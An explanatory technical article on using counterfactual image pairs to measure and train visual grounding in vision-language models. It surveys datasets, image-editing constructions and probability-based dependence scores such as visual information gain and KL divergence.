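# Counterfactual image pairs for training and testing visual grounding in multimodal models

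## Why a correct answer does not show that a model looked

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and writes text in reply. People use such models to read charts, describe photographs and answer questions about documents, and in most of these uses the reply is only worth having if it comes from the image. A counterfactual image pair is a way of checking whether it does. The pair consists of a picture and an altered copy, in which someone has removed or changed the content that decides the answer to a question. Researchers put the same question to the model with each image and compare the two replies. They also train models on such pairs. The property at stake is visual grounding, which here means that an answer depends on the picture content that justifies it. (Computer-vision papers also use the phrase for a different task, drawing a box around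 a named object.)

### From picture to answer

Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, has a typical design. It combines a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so each patch's features also carry some information about its surroundings. The connecting network then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, a list of numbers in the same format that the language model uses for words and pieces of words. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark of reading text from images, a picture of 896 by 896 pixels has 56 by 56 patches of 16 pixels a side, which become 784 visual tokens.

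The language model receives these tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question, and from there it works much as it would on text alone. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the sequence, and the model repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of that product, the log-probability, because logarithms turn the product into a sum:

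$$\log p(y \mid I, x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

Here *I* is the image, *x* the question, *y_t* the token at position *t* of the answer, and *y_{<t}* the tokens before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.11 − 0.69 = −0.80. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and lower values mean a less likely answer.

This procedure does not require the visual tokens to affect the output. They appear in the input alongside the text, and training determines how much influence they have.

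### What the word "banana" already supplies

A model receives a photograph of a ripe banana with the question "What colour is the banana?" and correctly answers "yellow". The answer may have come from the visual tokens, but a network trained on a large share of the written web gives "yellow" a high probability after that question even without a picture. This expectation, built from the question's wording and general knowledge, is the model's language prior.

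Running the same network without the image gives an estimate of the prior. Shin (2026), in *BTS*, deletes the image tokens from the prompt, keeps the question and the words written so far, and records the resulting probabilities. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "yellow" has a probability of 0.93 without the picture and 0.97 with it. The answer is the same in both runs, and the picture raises its log-probability only from −0.07 to −0.03. Shin cautions that the blind run is an approximation. The ideal measure is the model's average expectation over all the images that could accompany the question, which a prompt with no image may not produce.

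A benchmark that scores single images marks "yellow" as correct whether the model saw the color or guessed it. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that a high score mixes answers that came from the image with answers the model could have given from the question text. Harder questions don't solve this, since a hard question can still be answerable from text. How much a model can answer from its prior depends on the questions. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced every picture with noise and still saw an average above 95% on ordinary common-sense questions, while six open models fell to between 1 and 9% on the questions that Singla and colleagues wrote to require the image.

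Confusing remembering with looking can change which model seems best. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on counting the parts of familiar things, such as a rabbit's ears, in ordinary images and in images edited to show an unusual number. On an ordinary rabbit, a model gets the same answer by counting the ears or by remembering how many ears rabbits have. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, below the open-weight Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%.

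Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recoloured objects in photographs to contradict the noun, for instance by making a banana purple. Six models still reported the colour shown in 64 to 79% of cases. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09, a real but modest effect. The yellow banana therefore illustrates that a correct answer on a single image cannot rule out that the model answered without looking, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

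A model can also use the image and still answer from memory. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in their questions with a generic word ("parrot" became "animal"), accuracy hardly changed, and the models still tended to give the usual count. They think a model recognises the parrot in the image and then recalls how many legs parrots have. A blind run, which removes the image, would miss this. Without the image, the model no longer knows that the animal is a parrot, so its answer may well change, and it will seem to have been counting legs. To find out whether the legs affected the answer, one has to change the legs in the image and keep the rest of the parrot the same.

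### Holding the question fixed and changing the picture

*Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) uses a typical experimental intervention. It queries a model with an image and a question, then modifies the image and queries the same model again with exactly the same question. Because the wording is the same in both runs, any difference between the replies must come from the picture or from chance.

Models often sample their tokens at random, so an answer can change even when the input does not. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine commercial and open models an identical prompt twice, and the two runs agreed on only 77 to 95% of items, depending on the model. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image, and a pair test needs either many items or a model set to always choose the most probable token. An unchanged answer can also mislead,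 because the probabilities behind it may have shifted. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covered up objects in images and found that the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" often shrank without changing the answer.

The right response to an altered image depends on whether the alteration removes the evidence or changes it. If a grey patch covers the banana, the image no longer shows its colour, so the model should become less confident or say that it cannot tell. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses a stricter scoring rule that also requires the reply to name what is missing. If the banana has been painted purple instead, the model should change its answer to "purple".

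A model that still answers "yellow" makes a different error in each case. With the covered banana, "yellow" is a sensible guess because most bananas are yellow, and the error is stating it as confidently as before. With the purple banana, the answer is false.

Evidence-removed pairs have their own weakness, because many models have a strong habit of answering even when the evidence is missing. Lan and colleagues added an explicit "unknown" option to their questions and then withheld the image. Six of seven models never chose it, and the other chose it 11% of the time. Yet all seven models' accuracy fell to near chance without the image, so they had been using it. Failing to say "cannot tell" is thus weak evidence that a model ignores pictures. In some models the habit varies with the type of question. With no image supplied, Gemma-4-31B declined 293 of 300 spatial questions in *OneScene-Bench*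 (2026) but only 21 of 700 counting questions, and three other open models declined none. It is therefore better to compare confidence than refusals.

Evidence-changed pairs avoid that problem because they always have a definite right answer, but they also test how well the model sees. A model may fail on a five-legged horse because it cannot count legs in a small picture. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore sort the wrong answers. They take the usual count as a sign that the model relied on its prior, and any other wrong number as a sign of miscounting.

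An answer that changes with the image is a good sign only when the answer should depend on the image. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) showed three older models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour *this* strawberry is, the models were right more than 80% of the time. When asked what colour *most* strawberries are, they should have ignored the picture, but their accuracy fell from about 85% with normal images to between 38 and 47%.

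Erasing pixels does not always remove evidence. Luo and colleagues erase one essential part from a photograph, such as the spout of a kettle, fill in the background, and ask whether a spout is visible. The edited picture still shows the answer, "not visible", so this edit changes the evidence, as the purple banana does. Lan and colleagues black out an object along its exact outline and count "yes, it is there" as a failure. That seems harsh to me, since a black silhouette of a baseball glove is still some evidence of a glove, and they did find that covering the whole surrounding rectangle lowered the "yes" rate further. A workable test is whether a careful person could still answer from the altered image alone. If so, the edit has changed the evidence rather than removed it.

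### Two datasets that set the pattern

The idea is about ten years old and comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about photographs. The first large VQA dataset had patterns that a model could exploit without seeing the picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and few people ask about a clock tower unless they can see one.

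To address this, they built VQA v2. For each question, they showed a paid worker 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. Nearly every question in VQA v2 comes with two similar images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image must get at least one wrong. Accuracy fell from 60.4% on the old data to 54.2% on the new for the best of the three existing systems they tested, and from 48.2% to 41.4% for a model that read only the question.

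The balance was incomplete. For 22% of questions, the workers found no suitable partner among the 24 candidates. One example from Goyal and colleagues is "What color is the banana?", for which no worker could find a banana that wasn't yellow. About another 9% of questions ended up with the same answer for both images. Goyal and colleagues wrote that fine-grained editing of real photographs was not possible, so they had to find counterexamples rather than make them. Today's image editors can make the purple banana that workers could not find in 2016 from a short instruction.

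Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) also noted, in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, that training and test questions in VQA v2 still shared the same answer patterns, so a model could still benefit from memorising them. Their VQA-CP (for "changing priors") groups the existing questions by opening words and correct answer, then places each group wholly in training or wholly in test. In the version built from the first VQA dataset, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training, while "skiing" is the most common in the test set. On the version built from VQA v2, the question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 16.0% and the strongest system's from 59.7% to 36.3%. The strongest system's lead over the question-only model grew from 17 points to 20. This is a rough comparison because the two models differ in more than access to the image, but it suggests that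 the strongest system mainly lost the part of its score that came from the prior. VQA-CP can reveal such reliance across a whole test set, but it has no partner image for each question, so it cannot show whether the image affected any particular answer.

### The vocabulary of training

Counterfactual pairs can also be used to train models. A training loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired one, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. For language models, the loss is usually the negative log-probability of the correct next token, averaged over the training text, so a model that ignores the picture already has a loss close to the minimum on the yellow banana. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) made early use of altered images to change that in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They masked a man's green tie,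 kept the question about its colour, and made the training target "not green".

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one *y⁺* and a rejected one *y⁻*, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

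where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the model it started from, σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a reward function scores each, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the reward function checks only the final answer, "yellow" receives the full reward whether the model took it from the fruit or from the word.

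## How the altered image is made

Testing and training on image pairs both depend on how the altered image is made. Ideally it would lack the evidence for the answer and match the original in every other respect, but every method in use falls short of this in some way. As a result, a model's output can change for reasons other than the missing evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.97 for a photograph of a banana, and 0.60 once a black square covers the fruit. Part of the drop comes from the missing banana, but part may come from the square itself, which resembles little in the model's training data and can make the model less certain about everything. A black square of the same size over the tablecloth, which is irrelevant to the banana's color, might lower the probability to 0.85.

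An altered image can be "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. It can also leave some of the evidence in place or add evidence for a different answer. Methods that avoid one of these faults tend to be worse on another.

### Altering the whole picture

The simplest method is to remove the image entirely. Shin deletes the image tokens to estimate the language prior. This removes all visual evidence, but it also leaves the model with a question about a picture it does not have. Some models then decline to answer, as Gemma-4-31B did on nearly all the spatial questions in *OneScene-Bench*. A refusal shows that the model can detect a missing picture, but not that it would have used the picture's content.

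Replacing the original image with a blank one, usually black or grey, removes the image content but keeps the same number of visual tokens in the same positions. However, blank images hardly ever occur in ordinary use.

Shuffling cuts the picture into squares and puts them back in random order. This destroys shapes and positions but keeps colours, textures and any object smaller than a square. It suits a question about which cup is on the left, but works poorly for one about the colour of a banana, since the yellow squares stay yellow.

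Blur removes small print and fine detail but leaves large objects recognisable. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* that objects in photographs also stayed recognisable at high levels of Gaussian noise (a random amount added to each pixel), so they covered parts of the picture instead.

A mismatched image is another picture from the same dataset, used in place of the correct one. It requires no editing and looks natural, but it adds evidence of its own. If a photograph of a fire engine replaces one of a banana, "yellow" becomes less likely partly because the new image supports "red". The drop in probability then overstates how much the answer depended on the banana.

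### Covering part of the picture

Random patch masking divides the picture into a grid and blackens some of the squares. Wang and colleagues use squares 14 pixels wide and blacken each one independently with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.6, a road sign that fills four squares disappears completely in about 13% of masks (0.6⁴), while an object that fills forty squares practically never does. Random masking therefore degrades the evidence more often than it removes it, by an amount that varies from mask to mask. The method needs no labels, and drawing the mask takes almost no time, but running the model again on the masked picture slows training. In the training runs of Wang and colleagues, the time per step rose from 361 to 428 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 259 to 367 seconds for one with 7 billion, which ran on twice as many processors.

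A more selective mask covers the parts of the image that stand out. Wang and colleagues find them with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without labels. They take four of its middle layers, add up how much attention each patch receives from all the others, and black out the patches with the highest totals. This requires an extra run of DINOv2 for each image, and the parts that stand out may have nothing to do with the question. In a geometry diagram, the triangle stands out, but the answer may depend on a small "40°" beside one corner.

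Covering the object that determines the answer requires knowing where it is. *Evidence-RL* (2026) takes object boxes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects. The boxes were drawn for other purposes, so the marked object may not be the one that decides a given question. A rectangular cover avoids the silhouettes left by Lan and colleagues' masks but hides more of the background.

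Covering part of an image can affect a model simply because the cover looks strange, and researchers usually account for this with control regions. For each evidence region, *Evidence-RL* picks three random boxes of the same size that barely overlap it, alters all four regions in the same way, and measures how much each alteration lowers the answer's log-probability. If the alteration itself causes the drop, all four drops should be similar. On 500 counting questions, the average drop was 2.57 for the evidence region and 0.64 for the controls. The evidence region produced the larger drop in only 63% of cases, so the signal is real on average but unreliable for a single question. That share fell to 40% when a blank picture replaced the photograph, as expected if the signal came from the picture's content.

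### Painting an object out

Inpainting removes an object and fills the hole with plausible background, so the result can pass for an ordinary photograph. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) used it to build *BEAF*, a benchmark of photographs before and after such removals. They started from 500 COCO photographs. COCO's outlines often miss parts of an object, so they gave COCO's bounding boxes to SAM, a segmentation model, to get more complete outlines. They widened each outline by a margin and had LaMa, an inpainting model, fill the hole. Human annotators then sorted the results and repaired the faulty ones by hand. This produced 1,727 edited pictures.

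The hand repair was necessary because removed objects leave traces. SAM's outlines do not include shadows, so an object's shadow can remain on the floor after the object is removed. Other pictures kept afterimages or fragments, such as a cat's tail in an example from Moon and colleagues. If the question is "Is there a cat?" and the marked answer is now "no", a model that sees the tail and answers "yes" is marked wrong for a reasonable inference. A model trained on faulty edits could also learn to react to the smudge that inpainting leaves, and would then do well on inpainted pairs without having learned to recognize cats.

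Some inpainting models fill the hole with a new object. In *ReMOVE*, Chandrasekar, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) ran the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on the same hole with different random seeds. It often painted in a different object and only sometimes plain background. Moon and colleagues chose LaMa over diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion because it removed objects better. Whether a new object causes a problem depends on the question. If a dog has replaced the cat, the answer to "Is there a cat?" is still "no", but the recorded answer to "How many animals are there?" is wrong.

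Automatic checks can miss an edit that replaces an object instead of removing it. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches a text, reflects the absence of the cat but is about the same for a replacement as for a clean removal. Chandrasekar and colleagues propose a score that needs no reference picture. A vision model computes features for every patch of the edited image, and the score is the similarity between the average features inside the filled area and those outside it. For small holes, they first crop the picture so that the filled area makes up 30 to 50% of it. In a study with 20 people, this score agreed with people's preferences between edits 74.7% of the time, against 71.9% for LPIPS, an established measure that does use a reference picture. The score is higher when the filling resembles its surroundings, so an edit that removed one sheep from a flock and painted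 in another would probably pass. Image editors have improved since 2024, but a dataset that relies on them still needs a check of this kind, and preferably human review as well.

### Intervening inside the model

Two constructions leave the pixels alone and act on what the language model receives.

*Evidence-RL* lets the vision encoder process the real photograph, looks up which visual tokens belong to the evidence region, and replaces each of them with the mean of neighbouring tokens from outside the region. If the banana lies on a blue cloth, the replacement is roughly what the encoder produces for cloth. The argument for the mean treats a token *h* as the sum of a background part *b*, which fits the surroundings, and an evidence part *e*. The ideal edit would delete *e* and keep *b*. For small changes, the effect on the answer's score *F* is approximately

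$$\Delta F_{\text{mean}} \approx J(\delta - e), \qquad \Delta F_{\text{zero}} \approx -J(b + e)$$

where *J* measures how strongly the score responds to the token and δ is the difference between the neighbours' mean and the true background. Both expressions contain the wanted term, −*Je*. Mean replacement adds an error of *J*δ, which is small if the neighbours resemble the background. Setting the token to zero adds −*Jb*, because it deletes the background as well. For random noise, the derivation assumes that the background survives with noise on top. The implementation, however, substitutes pure noise with an average of zero, which throws the background away just as zeroing does.

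Tests on a model that had received no further training weakly supported the ranking. *Evidence-RL* scored each replacement by AUC, which here measures how well the shift in the model's output separates evidence regions from other regions (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). The mean scored 0.669, zero 0.641 and noise 0.629. These figures average two ways of reading the output. The mean led in both, but zero beat noise in one and narrowly lost to it in the other.

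Token replacement may also fail to remove the banana completely. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the tokens for the cloth, and therefore their mean, may already carry traces of the banana. Covering the pixels avoids this problem because it removes the banana before the encoder runs.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, block the language model's access to the picture. In every layer of a language model, each position in the sequence scores the positions before it, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and combines the contents of those positions in those proportions. Xiao and colleagues set the score to minus infinity in every layer wherever a text position would read from a visual token, which makes the weight exactly zero. The encoder still processes the real photograph, and the visual tokens stay in the sequence, so no positions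 shift, but the question and answer tokens get no information from them. For the text tokens, this is close to a conversation without pictures, which is a common kind of input in language model training.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so it does not work on commercial models that people can only query. Xiao and colleagues also use it to hide the whole picture, so one cannot tell from a drop in probability whether the answer came from the banana or from the cloth. They call the construction simplistic and suggest object-level edits as a next step. They estimate the extra arithmetic at under 1% of a training pass, which seems too low because the language model has to process the sequence a second time, even though the encoder runs only once. They report 13.2 GPU hours on the full data, about a tenth more than the 12.0 for ordinary DPO.

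### What happened when researchers swapped one construction for another

Three studies each trained the same model with different altered images, keeping the rest of the method fixed. Xiao and colleagues use preference training that penalises confidence in the blind condition. Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a bonus for responses that become less likely when the picture is masked. *VC-OPD* (Feng, 2026) trains a small model to imitate a larger one and gives more weight to the words for which the larger model needed the picture. Xiao and colleagues report F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, on the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The adversarial part asks about absent objects that usually accompany the ones in view. The other two studies report average accuracy over largely overlapping sets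 of reasoning benchmarks. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Altered image used in training | Xiao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Feng |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 47.92 | 46.64 |
| All black or fully masked | 84.7 | 48.51 | 47.64 |
| Blurred | 85.6 | | 48.47 |
| Shuffled | 85.9 | | |
| Random patches, 20% | | | 48.12 |
| Random patches, 60% | | 49.26 | 48.87 |
| Random patches, 80% | | 48.87 | |
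| One connected area, 60% | | | 48.69 |
| Most conspicuous patches | | worse than random | 48.87 |
| Random objects erased | | | 47.94 |
| Mismatched image | | | 44.36 |
| Attention to the picture blocked | 86.9 | | |

The clearest result is that a mismatched image worked less well than no altered image at all. Feng's model scored 44.36 with the mismatched image and 46.64 without an altered image. The 46.64 model skipped a preliminary phase in which the small model copies the larger one's correct answers. With that phase and no altered image, the score was 47.37, which is the fairer baseline. Feng concludes that unrelated evidence is not a suitable comparison. A likely reason is that nearly every word about the scene becomes improbable next to a picture of something else, so the method can no longer tell which words needed a close look at the image.

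Some of the gains are smaller when measured against the same baseline of 47.37. Masking the whole picture added 0.27 points, and erasing random objects added 0.57. Feng did not choose the erased objects for their relevance to the question, so many of those edits will have left the evidence untouched.

Wang and colleagues found that blacking out the whole image worked worse than masking part of it, and so did Feng. Wang and colleagues think a black comparison image teaches the model to attend to the picture regardless of its content, since any picture is more informative than black. Their training also broke down sooner with black images, producing responses full of irrelevant text. Both studies started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and used the same training questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent results would be.

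Xiao and colleagues got their worst results with black images and their best by blocking attention. Their explanation, that corrupted images are unnatural, fits this result, but they did not measure how unnatural each input is to the model, and shuffled photographs, which are surely stranger than blurred ones, did no worse. The 2.2-point gap between black images and blocked attention is about half of the method's total advantage over ordinary DPO, so the choice of construction matters.

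Smaller gaps are unreliable because training the same model twice with different random seeds gives different scores, and none of the three studies reports that spread for these comparisons. Wang and colleagues average eight answers per question, but all eight come from one trained model, so the average doesn't capture variation between training runs. The best available estimates of that variation are from other studies. Xiao and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.3 points over three seeds on text-only tests, and *Evidence-RL* found 0.04 to 0.50 on nine image benchmarks. By that measure, the 0.3-point difference between blur and shuffling is not meaningful, nor is the 0.18-point difference between scattered patches and one connected area in Feng's results. The 0.39-point difference between 60% and 80% masking is too small to show which ratio is better. The mismatched image's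 lower score and the gap between black and blocked attention are probably real. The advantage of partial over complete masking is likely real, mainly because it appeared twice.

### Why an imprecise mask can be good enough for training

An altered image gives a sharper test when the edit targets the evidence for the answer. *Evidence-RL* scores, from −1 to 1, how much more an answer depends on the evidence region than on the controls. The average score was 0.268 when the region was the COCO box for the relevant object and 0.015 when it was the box of a randomly chosen object. Random masking over the whole image was no better than chance at detecting dependence on the evidence (0.490).

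Yet Wang and colleagues trained a better model by masking random patches than by masking conspicuous ones, and Feng found that the two worked equally well. One plausible reason is that training averages over tens of thousands of questions, so a mask that misses the evidence wastes only one example, whereas in a test it gives a wrong verdict on that item. Random masks also cover small, inconspicuous evidence about as often as anything else, while a saliency mask can miss a label such as "40°" in a diagram every time. This may matter here because the training questions in both studies include many on mathematics and charts.

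Wang and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations. They first suggest that hiding whole conspicuous regions makes the model attend to all objects indiscriminately. Later they found that, in most comparisons, the trained models spread their attention slightly more widely over the picture after random masking, which they took as a sign that saliency masks make the model concentrate too much on one region. The differences were tiny (the largest was between medians of 0.9472 and 0.9403, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even), so they support neither explanation. They also inspected questions that only the model trained with random masking got right, and found that most of the other model's errors were misreadings of the picture. They did not report on questions that only the other model got right.

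Neither study tested a mask over the object that decides the answer. *Evidence-RL* did train with targeted replacement, and its model averaged 73.8, against 41.1 for a model retrained with the method of Wang and colleagues. But the retrained model had fallen into repetitive loops, and the two methods differ in much more than mask placement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting.

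## Measuring how much an answer depends on the picture

In a fictional example, a photograph of a birthday party shows six candles on a cake and, on the wall behind it, a balloon shaped like a 6. When asked "How old is the child?", a model answers "six" with a probability of 0.80. After an editor removes the candles, the probability of "six" falls to 0.60. For this one pair, the measured dependence of the answer on the candles can be anywhere from 0 to 0.70, depending on the score used.

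### Whether the answer changes

The crudest score checks whether the model's answer changes between the two images. Here it doesn't, so the score is zero, although the model has become noticeably less sure. Over a whole test set, researchers count the changed answers or compare accuracy on the original and altered images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, measures how much accuracy drops when the real images are shuffled and when they are replaced with blank ones. It also counts how often the answer stays the same after shuffling, comparing the answers extracted from the replies because a model can word one diagnosis in two ways.

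A difference in accuracy is a net figure. If the image corrects 30% of a model's answers and makes another 10% wrong, the difference is 20 points, the same as if it corrected 20% and made none wrong. The medical study therefore also counts the two groups separately. It treats items that a model gets right only with the shuffled image as especially informative, on the grounds that chance is unlikely to produce them in a model that relies on the image. How unlikely depends on the answer format. A model that is 80% accurate on real images and guesses among four options on shuffled ones would still get 5% of items right only with the shuffled image (0.2 × 0.25).

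Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the image. Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on Singla and colleagues' base questions and 42.0% on the variant they wrote directly from the image, but they call that drop only suggestive because the new questions may be harder. They rely instead on comparing accuracy on the same questions with and without the image. On the base questions, models were right 40 to 69% of the time with the image and 5 to 9% without it.

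An answer may change when the picture does and still be wrong. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) starts from the model's own explanation of its answer. A language model identifies a visual feature cited in the explanation and writes an instruction for an image editor to alter it. A judge model then gives one point if the new answer is consistent with the edit and one if the new explanation reflects it, and multiplies the two, so the model scores only if it meets both conditions. If the edit removes a balloon and leaves four candles on a cake, "four" passes as the new answer and "seven" fails, though both differ from the original answer. Pair accuracy (the share of pairs with both answers right) and the collapse rate (the share that get the same answer for both images although the right answer changed) also take the right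 answers into account.

### Visual information gain

Visual information gain replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a difference of log-probabilities. For a response *y* to an image *I* and an altered image *I′*,

$$\mathrm{VIG}(y) = \log p(y \mid I, x) - \log p(y \mid I', x)$$

For the party, the gain is log 0.80 − log 0.60 = 0.288, using natural logarithms, which means the candles make "six" 1.33 times as probable (e^0.288). Xiao and colleagues compute the gain for whole responses, with blocked attention as the blind condition.

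Like the log-probability, the gain is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own gain. Suppose the model writes "six years" and is certain of the word "years" with or without the candles. The total gain is still 0.288, but the average per token drops to 0.144. Neither number is comparable between a one-word answer and a paragraph, because the sum grows with the number of words that depend on the picture and the average shrinks with the number that don't.

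*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) uses the average, with a heavily blurred picture as the altered image. In one caption, the word "black" had a gain of 6.08, which means that it was over 400 times as probable with the original picture as with the blurred one. "The" had a gain of 0.03, and a hyphen had a gain of −1.10, which means that the original picture made it less probable. Lee and Hwang also scored one caption, about a white cat sitting next to its bowl, with different pictures. The gain was 0.923 for the matching photograph, 0.409 for a cat of another colour and −0.520 for a dog.

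Because no probability exceeds 1, the gain cannot exceed −log *p*(*y* | *I′*, *x*), a ceiling that depends on the question. The answer "yellow" for the banana has probability 0.93 without the picture, so it can gain at most 0.07. An answer to a yes/no question with an even prior can gain at most 0.69. This limit may partly explain why Lee and Hwang found gains centred near zero on POPE, even though its yes/no questions require the image. They interpret the result as a balance between visual and textual cues. Another possible reason is that their model had finished only its first training stage, on image captions, and may have been bad at answering questions.

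Lee and Hwang apply the formula to the dataset's reference answer, so their gain measures how far the picture moves the model towards the right answer. *Evidence-RL* applies it to the model's own answer, right or wrong, so its score measures only how much that answer depends on the picture.

### Comparing the whole distribution

The gain tracks a single answer. The KL divergence compares the probabilities of every possible next token, written *p* for the original image and *q* for the altered one:

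$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the model's other candidates are "five" at 0.15 and "seven" at 0.05, and these rise to 0.30 and 0.10 when the candles are removed. The three terms are then 0.230, −0.104 and −0.035, which sum to a divergence of 0.092. The divergence is the average gain over the answers the model would draw with the original image. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

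A response has one such value at each position. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring What Matters*, average over all positions. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, average only the 30% of positions with the largest divergence, because they found that the picture matters most early in a response and later words dilute the score. They call a response a language shortcut if this average is 1.0 or less, a cutoff they placed near the lowest quarter of their own scores. Any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the share of cases in which a model detected a blank image, shifted its probabilities and still made up an answer from 35.8% to 14.7%.

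The exact sum runs over a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, avoid it with an estimator that John Schulman proposed in 2020. It needs only the token *v* that the model actually wrote:

$$r = \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad \hat{D} = r - 1 - \log r$$

For "six", *r* is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.038. For "five" and "seven", *r* is 2 and the estimate is 0.307. The model writes "six" 80% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.8 × 0.038 + 0.2 × 0.307 = 0.092, which is the exact divergence. The two match because −log *r* averages to the divergence by definition and *r* − 1 averages to zero (multiplying each *q*/*p* by *p* and summing gives 1). Adding *r* − 1 to −log *r* makes every estimate non-negative, since log *r* never exceeds *r* − 1.

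The estimate discards the sign, so it doesn't distinguish words the image made more likely from words it made less likely. "Five" scores eight times as high as "six", although the candles made "five" less likely. For single tokens, Song and colleagues instead use 1 − *r*, which gives 0.25 for "six" and −1 for "five". This score cannot exceed 1, so one extremely image-dependent word cannot outweigh all the others.

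The estimate can also be very noisy. If a token has a probability of 0.001 with the picture and 0.5 without it, *r* is 500. The model writes that token only once in a thousand times, but the estimate is then 493. Ye and colleagues call the estimator low-variance, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that nothing guarantees this and that its variance can be unbounded. They instead compute the exact divergence at each position of the sampled text, which is also unbiased and never noisier than averaging the plain log-ratios. They treat this as adding no overhead because the model already produces all the probabilities, whereas Ye and colleagues object to the memory it takes. Amini and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2, a small text-only model. Memory matters more for long responses from a large model, though software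 can compute the divergence in blocks and discard the probabilities as it goes.

The ratio also needs the original image's probability on the bottom, but Wang and colleagues print the formula with it on top. For tokens that the model wrote with the original image, their version averages to 0.075 in the party example instead of 0.092. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a machine-learning library, such a mismatch still gives a non-negative measure of difference, but it doesn't estimate either KL divergence. The mistake may be only in the notation. Either way, divergences from different papers may not be on the same scale.

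### How the gain relates to mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a given question, the mutual information between picture and answer is

$$\mathrm{MI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid I, x)}{\bar{p}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where *p̄* is the model's average prediction over all the pictures that could accompany the question, and the expectation runs over those pictures and the answers that the model draws for each. The term in brackets is the gain for one picture and one answer, with *p̄* as the blind run. This is why Xiao and colleagues define their score as a pointwise mutual information. Single gains can be negative, but their average cannot.

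In practice a blind run gives some other distribution *b* instead of *p̄*. The average gain then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{VIG}] = \mathrm{MI} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p} \,\|\, b)$$

The extra term is never negative, so on average the gain overstates the mutual information, especially for models that behave oddly without a picture. For example, a model might give "yellow" a probability of 0.93 for every banana, including purple ones, but only 0.01 on a blank image, because there it usually says that it sees nothing. The content of the photograph has no effect on the model's answer, so the mutual information is zero, yet each "yellow" has a gain of 4.5.

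*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) handles the blind run differently in a related score for text. It fine-tunes one copy of a model with the input and another without it, so the blind copy has learned to work without an input. This requires two training runs, and the result describes what such a model could extract from the input, not how an existing model behaves.

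The equations above hold for answers sampled from the model. Xiao and colleagues instead average over the preferred responses in a dataset, so their average only roughly approximates mutual information.

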